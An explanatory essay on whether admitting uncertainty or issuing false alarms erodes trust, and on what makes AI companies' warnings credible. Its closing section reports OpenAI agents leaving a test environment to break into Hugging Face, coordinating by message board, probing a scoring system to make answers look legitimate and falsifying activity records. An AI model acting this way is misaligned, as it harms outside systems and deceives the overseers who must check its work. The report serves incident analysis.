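Some critics argue that warnings of extinction from AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and that this suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

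Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

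The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence for this increase was weaker when the question used a ten-point scale. Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently, and people rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. The result in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, although a small effect remains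 possible.

Five headlines and an immediate questionnaire can't show what two years of alarming news would do. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they didn't have to choose between dangers as legislators, newspapers and funders do. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but not as settling questions about political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. If a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year and gives six of them to catastrophic risk, it has four left for everything else, however concerned its voters remain about bias and jobs.

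## Do admitted uncertainty and false alarms reduce trust?

A company that publishes an early guess admits uncertainty, and it may later have to say that the danger never existed. Managers often expect both admissions to reduce trust. In most experiments, giving a numerical range reduced trust almost not at all, while vaguely admitting doubt reduced it somewhat more. There is less evidence on false alarms, it is partly contradictory, and little of it comes from situations that resemble a warning from an AI company.

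Researchers measure trust in the number, trust in the source and willingness to act separately, because these can move in different directions. A family may doubt a tornado forecast but still respect the forecaster and take shelter, while others may believe the forecast and do nothing.

### Ranges and vague admissions

The most systematic tests concern official statistics. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a statement that it was uncertain and "could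 be somewhat higher or lower".

On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 wasn't statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the sentence.

In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news item about a fall in unemployment, which expressed the uncertainty in one of seven ways or not at all. A range beside a best estimate didn't significantly lower trust in the number, but a range without a best estimate and "±99,000" both did. The fourth experiment used a more contested subject, migration from the European Union, and a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people. Only the sentence that explicitly stated the uncertainty lowered trust in the number. Compared with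 giving no uncertainty, no format significantly lowered trust in the civil servants behind the figures in either experiment. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did.

Psychologists often express such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The table gives the pooled results of the four online experiments. Its last column converts d into the chance that a random reader who saw no uncertainty is more trusting than a random reader who saw some, assuming answers follow a bell curve. A chance of 50% would mean no effect.

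| Expression of doubt | What readers judged | Fall in trust (d) | Chance that the reader who saw no doubt is more trusting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range with best estimate | The number | 0.15 | 54% |
| Range with best estimate | The source | 0.03 | 51% |
| Explicit sentence | The number | 0.55 | 65% |
| Explicit sentence | The source | 0.21 | 56% |

The BBC experiment took place in October 2019 on a live article about unemployment. Each reader saw one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the rate had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 people in the final sample had about the same trust in the figure and in the statisticians whichever version they saw. They had volunteered, about three-quarters of them were men, and they already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7.

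Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust in any of these experiments, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. A company that writes "an estimated 30%" may therefore keep its readers' trust but fail to convey that the figure is uncertain.

People should rely less on a number when they learn it is uncertain, so a fall in trust in the number isn't always bad. But in the second experiment, with 877 people, the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was, even though some saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. If the company gives only the range, many people could therefore think 11% to 60% is about as uncertain as 25% to 35%. The company should also say that the range is wide and explain why.

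### Larger samples and forecasts

The results held up fairly well during the early pandemic, when the numbers concerned a new and deadly disease. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. All read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Mentioning uncertainty lowered trust so little that it takes a sample of thousands to detect the effect. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence about "some uncertainty" lowered it by 0.26. The sentence also lowered trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on trust in them.

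AI warnings usually concern the future, so the team's second study is more relevant here. In May 2020, 2,309 people in Britain read either an estimate of current daily deaths (555, with a range of 439 to 698) or a forecast for the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Even when no uncertainty was stated, readers considered the forecast less certain than the estimate. Adding the range didn't significantly reduce trust in either figure or its source. The vague sentence about uncertainty reduced trust in the number but not in the source.

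The comparison between present and future is imperfect because the experimenters used real figures and the forecast had a much wider range. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. The case for ranges is therefore weaker for forecasts than for current statistics.

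The experiments support using numbers rather than an unquantified phrase such as "we cannot rule out", though none of them tested that phrase. In both sets of experiments, the vague sentence weakened confidence in a figure readers had just seen, whereas OpenAI's August 2026 statement about Astra contained no figure. Numbers may still be better because people tend to prefer a known risk to an unknown one. With a range, they can at least see how large the uncertainty is, which may make the speaker look less incompetent.

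Telling people that information may change seems safer than telling them to be wary of it. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports an experiment with two banners shown above search results. Google's own notice that results were changing quickly had no effect on trust, but a general warning about the reputation of sources, written by the experimenters, lowered trust in accurate results by about a quarter of a point. Kerr and colleagues mention a similar finding, in which a note that an estimate of British economic growth would probably be revised didn't reduce trust in its source. A company that promises an update on a fixed date is making the safer admission, that its information may change.

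### Trusting a message without following it

A message can gain trust while losing support. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared one-sided official messages with versions that gave both risks and benefits, stated what was unknown and described the quality of the evidence.

Their first experiment, in April 2021, concerned COVID-19 vaccines. About half of the 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read a text, adapted from the National Health Service website, that called the vaccines safe and effective. The others read a version almost twice as long, with trial results and the frequency of side effects. The two groups trusted what they read about equally, with averages of 5.28 and 5.39 out of 7, and were equally willing to get vaccinated.

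In the second experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a nuclear power plant. Those who read the balanced version had more trust in the information (4.92 against 4.70) and in the people who had produced it (4.63 against 4.35). But those who read the one-sided version showed more support for building the plant. The experimenters hadn't measured support beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the one-sided text had raised it or the balanced one had lowered it.

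On both topics, the balanced version earned more trust from people who were initially sceptical. Among the most enthusiastic 14% of the vaccine group, the one-sided version did slightly better. This could be a reason for an AI developer to include bad news when describing a model's safety, because the readers it most needs to convince are already sceptical. The case for balance in warnings is weaker because both one-sided messages argued for a product or project. The balanced versions also differed in several ways at once, so the gain in trust can't be attributed to admitted uncertainty alone.

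### One uncertain source, or several that disagree

Disagreement among experts is a different kind of uncertainty from a range given by one expert. *Key topics in pandemic health risk communication* cites Gustafson and Rice's review of experiments, which treats conflict within science as a separate category because types of uncertainty differ in their effects on trust. Kerr and colleagues likewise contrast their own numerical ranges with experiments that presented conflicting or changing information. Some of those experiments found that the message or its source lost credibility.

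A likely reason is that disagreement makes readers decide whom to believe, usually without being able to check the evidence. If a company puts the chance that its model can attack a hospital network at between 10% and 60%, readers learn how uncertain the company is. If the company instead says 10% and a government laboratory says 60%, at least one of them looks wrong, and anyone who would rather do nothing can cite the lower estimate.

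The company and the laboratory could reduce this problem with a joint statement that gives both estimates and explains why they differ. For example, the laboratory may have let the model run for longer. Hiding the disagreement would be riskier, since a reporter could discover it later.

Reviews of pandemic communication are less favourable than the experiments with ranges. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty in the context of personalised nutrition* (Lee, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a scoping review by Ratcliff, Wicke and colleagues found that uncertainty often had neutral or negative effects on trust, credibility and support for science. That review covered uncertainty that people experienced as well as uncertainty that officials communicated, so it doesn't show how ranges in particular affect trust. Officials also can't avoid the problem by staying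 quiet. *A comparative analysis of experienced uncertainties in relation to risk communication*, a qualitative study in four countries, concluded that uncertainties officials left unaddressed could affect both trust and compliance.

Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which people felt more positive about personalised diets when the text described the science as certain. This is weak evidence, because the analysis kept only the 261 of 716 participants who either read the certain version and agreed that the science was certain, or read the other version and disagreed. Believers and doubters would probably have had different attitudes to the diets even if the wording had no effect.

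*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a commentary written after the pandemic, concludes that whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust depends on the type of uncertainty, how it is worded and how credible the communicator already is. An AI company can control the type and wording much more easily than its existing credibility.

### When a confident claim proves wrong

Most experiments don't tell participants whether the message turned out to be right. The one in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) did. In November 2020, the researchers asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would bring infections down. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data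 didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" bring infections down. Both groups then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

Trust in the representative was about the same in both groups after the announcement. It fell in both after the contradiction, but further among those who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap between the groups of d = 0.34. Willingness to get vaccinated also fell further in that group, although the remaining gap (d = 0.20) could have been due to chance. Admitting uncertainty seems to have limited the loss of trust even though the cautious representative was also wrong, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%.

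Participants read an imaginary announcement and completed the experiment in one sitting. The two versions also differed in more than the range, so the explanation or the hopeful tone may account for part of the effect. Batteux and colleagues mention related research with mixed results. People who read about a terrorist attack found forecasters who had admitted uncertainty beforehand more credible. After an unlikely geological event, credibility did not clearly differ between certain and uncertain forecasters.

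These experiments don't directly measure how much trust a company loses when someone exposes its concealment. The confident representative overstated a fact, but a company that hides a test result withholds something it knows. People would judge its honesty as well as its competence, so the loss is probably larger.

The closest field comparison comes from volcanoes. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe with failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia (1985), Ontake in Japan (2014) and Whakaari in New Zealand (2019). The eruption feared at La Soufrière never came, but later assessments judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn brought lasting criticism. However, people died in those three eruptions, so the comparison can't separate anger at the silence from anger at the deaths.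 The officials who gave no warning may also have missed the danger rather than concealed it.

### Tornado warnings and the "cry wolf" effect

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes them a good test of whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes and places. A ratio one standard deviation higher, roughly the step from an average area to one in the top sixth, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

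The study measures deaths and injuries, so it doesn't rely on people behaving as they say they will in surveys. But it doesn't measure trust, and areas with more false alarms may differ in ways that the adjustment missed. It also compares rates, so it can't show how much harm a single false alarm does.

Some forecasters are convinced that frequent false alarms lead to deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes one from Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, as having "no doubt" that the high false-alarm ratio killed people in 2011. This opinion is informed, but it doesn't show whether fewer people would have died with fewer false alarms.

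Survey results are more reassuring. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports four surveys covering 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and compares their views with the actual false-alarm ratios in their counties. It disputes the earlier research and the worry that false alarms make people complacent. The disagreement may come partly from what each side measured, since a resident can say in a survey that false alarms don't bother her and still react more slowly to a siren. People also differ in what they count as a false alarm. If a tornado passes two miles away, one household may think the warning was a mistake while another thinks it had a lucky escape.

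Research on machine alarms is just as mixed. Designers often make alarms very sensitive so that they miss as few dangers as possible, which produces many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which false alarms led operators to trust the alarm less, react more slowly or ignore it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies with the same result, but also some in which drivers responded about equally often whatever the false-alarm rate. In one of them, drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable alarm were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

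Precautionary designations resemble sensitive alarms, but they are much less frequent. A driver in a simulator may hear dozens of alarms in an hour, while a company might issue a few public warnings in a year. The simulator results are therefore better evidence of how drivers form habits around repeated alarms than of how false warnings affect a company's reputation.

### What false alarms do to the disclosure bar

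The earlier calculation should also include lost trust. It put the threshold for a public warning at 2%, assuming that a true warning averts 100 units of harm and a false one causes 2. Suppose each false alarm also makes people respond 5% less to one later, real warning that would have averted 100 units. That adds 5 units of harm, so each false alarm causes 7 in total and the threshold rises to 7/107, or about 6.5%.

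Silence can also reduce trust. Suppose that if the danger is real, the public will learn that the company kept quiet and respond 30% less to the later warning. That adds 30 units to the benefit of speaking now and lowers the bar to 7/137, or about 5.1%. The risk of exposure lowers the bar only a little, even though 30% is six times 5%, because at these probabilities the danger is usually not real. The bar drops further if people also resent silence about dangers that turn out not to be real, as many did after the wiki incident.

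These percentages are invented, and the tornado research can't supply real ones. But they suggest that even a small effect on how people respond to later warnings could triple the evidence a company needs before it warns the public. A confidential notice to a regulator doesn't affect how the public responds to later warnings, so the much lower threshold for sending one can stay roughly the same.

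The wording may matter as much as the number of warnings. Warnings issued when the risk is just 2% would be false alarms more often than tornado warnings are. If the company simply called the model dangerous each time, people would have good reason to stop listening. Telling them the chance of disaster was about 1 in 50 would prepare them for most warnings to pass without one. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that compliance suffers most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions, and suggests presenting them as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do.

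### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain among recent recipients. They lifted the pause ten days later. Some critics worried that the pause would discourage vaccination in general.

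*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) used two large web surveys to track attitudes before, during and after the pause. Among 56,193 unvaccinated respondents, the share who meant to delay or refuse vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. If the pause had badly damaged confidence, the rise should have accelerated.

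That pattern is reassuring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pause. The whole country heard the news at once, so there was no comparison group. The unvaccinated group was also changing. If 60 out of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and ten of the willing ones get vaccinated, the hesitant share rises from 60% to 67% without anyone changing their mind. The levelling-off may therefore mean that fewer willing people were leaving the group. In addition, a second questionnaire began a week after the pause ended. Only 5% to 7% of the people who saw either survey agreed to take part.

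When the second survey told people about the clots, 48.3% of unvaccinated respondents said the information made them less willing to get the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43.1% said it made them less willing to get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. Their answers depended heavily on whether they trusted the CDC.

| Response to information about the pause | Trusted the CDC | Didn't trust the CDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
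| Less willing to get a different vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |
| More willing to get a different vaccine | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| More trust in the safety monitoring system | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in the safety monitoring system | 13.3% | 51.6% |

People who trusted the agency mostly took the disclosure as a sign that its safety system worked, while those who didn't felt it confirmed their suspicions. A disclosure can therefore widen an existing gap in trust even if average trust barely changes.

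Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, found less damage to people's willingness to get the other vaccines. They surveyed 557 unvaccinated adults during the pause, in two groups, one of which included only people with neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Nearly half of each group had less confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but about three-quarters reported no change in their intention to get one of the others. Part of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from how the questions were worded. Salmon's team asked people how the information had changed their willingness. Mishra and Dexter asked people to consider what they would have thought without the pause, which they believe is less likely to exaggerate shifts. Neither team tracked who got vaccinated.

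The official web page mentioned only "a small number of reports" of clots. When Mishra and Dexter asked people to guess the number, 69% of the more sceptical group and 47% of the other group guessed 100 or more. The actual number was six, and printing it would have been more accurate and less alarming. The title of a 2021 paper they cite, by Petersen and colleagues, describes the same pattern as in the nuclear power experiment: openness about vaccines' drawbacks "decreases acceptance but increases trust".

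The best evidence on behaviour comes from Europe, where some countries paused the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in mid-March 2021 and others didn't. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared the change in uptake in countries that paused with the change in those that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. It found a shift away from the AstraZeneca vaccine but no significant difference in overall vaccine uptake.

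This is better evidence about cause than a national survey, provided that the two sets of countries would otherwise have had similar trends. It could still miss part of the damage, because people in countries that didn't pause also read about the clots and their neighbours' decisions. Any discouragement that was equal in both sets of countries would not show up in the difference between them.

### How far does this carry over to AI companies?

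None of these experiments asked people about an AI developer. The sources were mostly unnamed reports, or civil servants, statisticians and health officials who gain little from the public's reaction. An AI company can profit from looking powerful or responsible, so readers may take the same numerical range as marketing or legal cover. Earlier research discussed by van der Bles and colleagues found that some people thought a source that gave ranges was honest and competent, while others thought it was dishonest and incompetent. Lee and colleagues add that where trust is already low, admitting uncertainty can look like avoiding accountability, although people distrust flat claims of safety even more. The split over the CDC suggests that a company's existing reputation could easily matter more than the format of its numbers.

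The vaccine pauses also differ from a pause by an AI company because regulators paused products that other organisations sold. People who still wanted a vaccine could usually get a different one. A fairly close parallel would be AISI announcing doubts about a model whose users could switch to a competitor's. A developer that announces doubts about its own model is judging a product it also sells.

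Estimates of AI risk also rest on weaker evidence than the figures in most experiments. Unemployment statistics come from large surveys that officials repeat with the same methods, while a company's figure may be a few experts' guess. The experiments mostly tested uncertainty about the number itself, and van der Bles and colleagues called for more research on uncertainty about the quality of the evidence. A wide range is less of a problem. In their third experiment, the range for the fall in unemployment ran from 17,000 to 215,000, and readers who also saw the best estimate didn't trust the number significantly less.

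Fear may also change the result, since unemployment figures and tiger numbers don't make people afraid for their lives. The pandemic studies partly address this objection, because people were reading about hospital care and deaths while the disease was spreading around them. But that danger was already visible, whereas people warned about an AI catastrophe would have to take seriously something that has never happened.

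Nearly all the experiments tested a single message, but AI companies have been issuing warnings and incident reports for months. The tornado research covers repeated warnings, but residents can usually find out within an hour whether a tornado came. With AI, people may never find out whether the danger was real, because a warning can look like a false alarm when precautions prevent the harm. Warnings about AI could therefore lose their effect faster than weather warnings.

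An experiment could test some of this by having participants read about a dangerous model from either a company or a government laboratory. The source would give a range with a best estimate, say only that it "cannot rule out" the danger, or say nothing until a newspaper exposed the finding. Half the participants in each condition would then learn that the danger was real and half that it wasn't, making 12 groups. All of them would judge the source, a new warning and the number, if they had seen one. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups requires about 16/d² people in each, which is 400 for d = 0.2, or 4,800 in total. At the roughly £2 that Kerr and colleagues paid each participant in their British study, the payments would total about £9,600. Any frontier developer could afford that, but an outside group should run the study because people might not believe a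 company's own research on public trust in it.

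## What makes a company's warning about its own product credible?

People may not believe a company's warnings about its own product, or its research on whether the public trusts those warnings. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Both figures predate the incidents of 2026, which are unlikely to have increased confidence.

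Even people who don't trust a company's motives have more reason to believe its warning if outsiders can check it, or if the company would lose a lot by issuing a false one.

### Three versions of the marketing charge

Critics often say that AI companies' warnings are marketing, but they mean at least three different things by it.

A company that warns its product is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, jokes that a technology that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle your email. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) accepts that the risk may be real, but thinks the warning helps to sell the product either way, even if nobody intends it to. The columnist Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that studies since the 1940s have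 found that admitting a weakness can make a pitch more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that the companies' talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash before they listed their shares.

The second version is that companies want regulation because it would shut out rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for this purpose. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. (LeCun now runs an AI company himself, so he has a stake in the question too.)

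The third complaint is that warnings about distant risks distract people from present ones. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a similar complaint in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), pointing out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that catastrophe headlines reduce readers' concern about present harms, but such experiments can't show what a company intends by its warnings.

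These charges need separate answers. California's law would be a poor way to shut out small rivals, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But this doesn't answer the charge that companies warn of danger to help sell their products.

### Does it matter that the concern is older than the companies?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks all three stories are plainly false. He first replies, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. He also lists people who left AI companies and kept warning, some of whom gave up valuable shares to do so.

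He describes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is a better example.

Alexander's second reply is that company leaders voiced these fears before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between developers.

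This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell Claude. It is almost no help in judging whether a particular model is dangerous, since people can be sincere for 13 years and still be wrong. A sincere person with shares to sell can also time a warning to their advantage or let the marketing department choose the examples.

The survey is better evidence about whether AI in general is dangerous, because the academics had less to gain from saying that it is. It doesn't show whether a company exaggerated what its newest model did in a test last month.

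A company's motive matters most when nobody can check its warning. If warnings are good for business, a company may also issue them about harmless models, which makes each warning weaker evidence of danger. But if a government laboratory tests the model, its result is equally credible whatever the company hoped to gain.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Critics often cite GPT-2 as the original false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model, which could continue a short prompt into a plausible news story. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation.

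OpenAI then released the model in stages. A version with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied what people might do with it. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. Another partner found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

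Olson writes that nothing happened except that people grew more curious about OpenAI's work. That is roughly right about the harm, but OpenAI had warned of possible misuse, not predicted a disaster. The staged release also let OpenAI collect evidence before each step, but outsiders limited how long it could do so. In August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the largest model.

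The delayed release of GPT-2 is weak evidence for or against OpenAI's sincerity, because the company gave up so little by waiting. The model wasn't a product and had no paying customers.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted Mythos Preview, because companies would have paid to use the model. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under Project Glasswing. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

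*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) makes the main technical claims. It reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

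According to a footnote, the Firefox test used a stripped-down copy of part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. This makes the result less alarming. The comparison between the two models is still fair, but the 181 successes don't show that there are 181 ways to take over someone's computer.

Carlini and colleagues also claimed to have found thousands of further serious flaws. Professional reviewers, whom Anthropic was paying, had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The larger total assumes that the unchecked reports are about as reliable. They may not be, because the 198 probably weren't a random sample: Anthropic first sent the reviewers the flaws that looked most severe.

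Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the unpatched ones would have helped attackers. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* noted that plenty of questions remained while the model was unreleased, and Olson thought the warnings were difficult to judge without any insight into the model. Restricting the model cost Anthropic sales, which made its warning look more sincere, but it also stopped most people from testing the warning.

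AISI did have access, and in its test on a simulated network, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This supported the general claim that the model was unusually good at attacks, but a test on a simulated network couldn't confirm the claim about thousands of flaws in real software.

The best public evidence came from flaws that software makers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone with the right skills can compare the code before and after the fix to see whether the bug was real.

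### Proving that a secret finding exists

For unpatched flaws, Anthropic used a cryptographic commitment, which lets a company keep a document secret and later prove that it had the document on a certain date.

1. The company writes its finding in a file and keeps the file secret.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Anthropic used a version of SHA-3 that produces 56 characters.
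3. It publishes the string, called a hash, on a known date. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file.
4. Once software makers have fixed the flaw, the company publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the same formula on the file. If the result matches the published hash, the company had that exact file on that date. Changing even one comma would produce a completely different hash.

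The company might try to cheat by preparing two files with the same hash, one alarming and one dull, and later revealing whichever suited it. SHA-3 makes this impractical. The version Anthropic used has 2²²⁴ possible outputs, and finding any two matching files takes about 2¹¹² attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that is more than 160 million years.

Anthropic's post lists 15 hashes for flaws or attacks involving web browsers, phones and the Linux operating system, among others. The company promised to publish the document behind each hash once its disclosure process was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August. In mid-July the post still showed only the hashes.

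Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the hashed files could be empty. Even after the company reveals a file, the hash shows only that the file existed when the hash was published. Experts still have to judge whether the flaw is serious, and the hash can't show that the model found it without human help.

A company with an uncertain finding could use the same method with two precautions. First, it would need to add a long random string to the file. If the file contained only "we estimate a 30% chance", an outsider could discover the estimate by hashing that sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. Second, it should say how many files it is committing to and promise to reveal them all, as Anthropic did for the flaws in its post. Otherwise, it could publish hashes of 20 different estimates and later reveal only the one that looked best in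 hindsight.

The method would help most when people later ask what a company knew and when. If a developer hashed its first internal assessment of an incident, it couldn't quietly rewrite the assessment before publishing it two months later.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face break-in?

Outsiders need to see the evidence to judge whether a company has given a full account of an incident, because a hash can't show that. The best example of this so far is the investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

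| Date in 2026 | Who | What they disclosed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | Break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Tells the public about the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
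| 21 July | OpenAI | Tells the public |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | Publishes a technical account |
| 5 August | OpenAI | Gives more detail at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Publishes a 37-page report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | Publish a 91-page report |

OpenAI told the victim and the public within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible. That was far quicker than in the Medicare case, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so silence would have been risky.

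OpenAI could have known sooner. On 27 June, a security alert had pointed staff to unusual activity by agents in a test, and they decided not to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut the system down, but cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI admitted in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

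These admissions make OpenAI's report more believable, since a company wouldn't invent them to look good. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents and that its report had much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's.

### What the outside investigators added

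METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, jointly produced *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had already revealed that the agents were using an improvised message board. The report showed that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

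METR also found that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that the agents could make their answers look legitimate. News reports had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents could already produce those within hours. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own activity records. The investigators found such falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

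The investigators gave a partial answer about the missing instructions. The agents' instructions had told them to use one particular approach and warned that they would fail if they used another, so the agents knew they were breaking the rules of the test.

These findings are more worrying than one badly behaved agent, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to want them published, which makes the report more credible. But the investigation wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI controlled most of its conditions.

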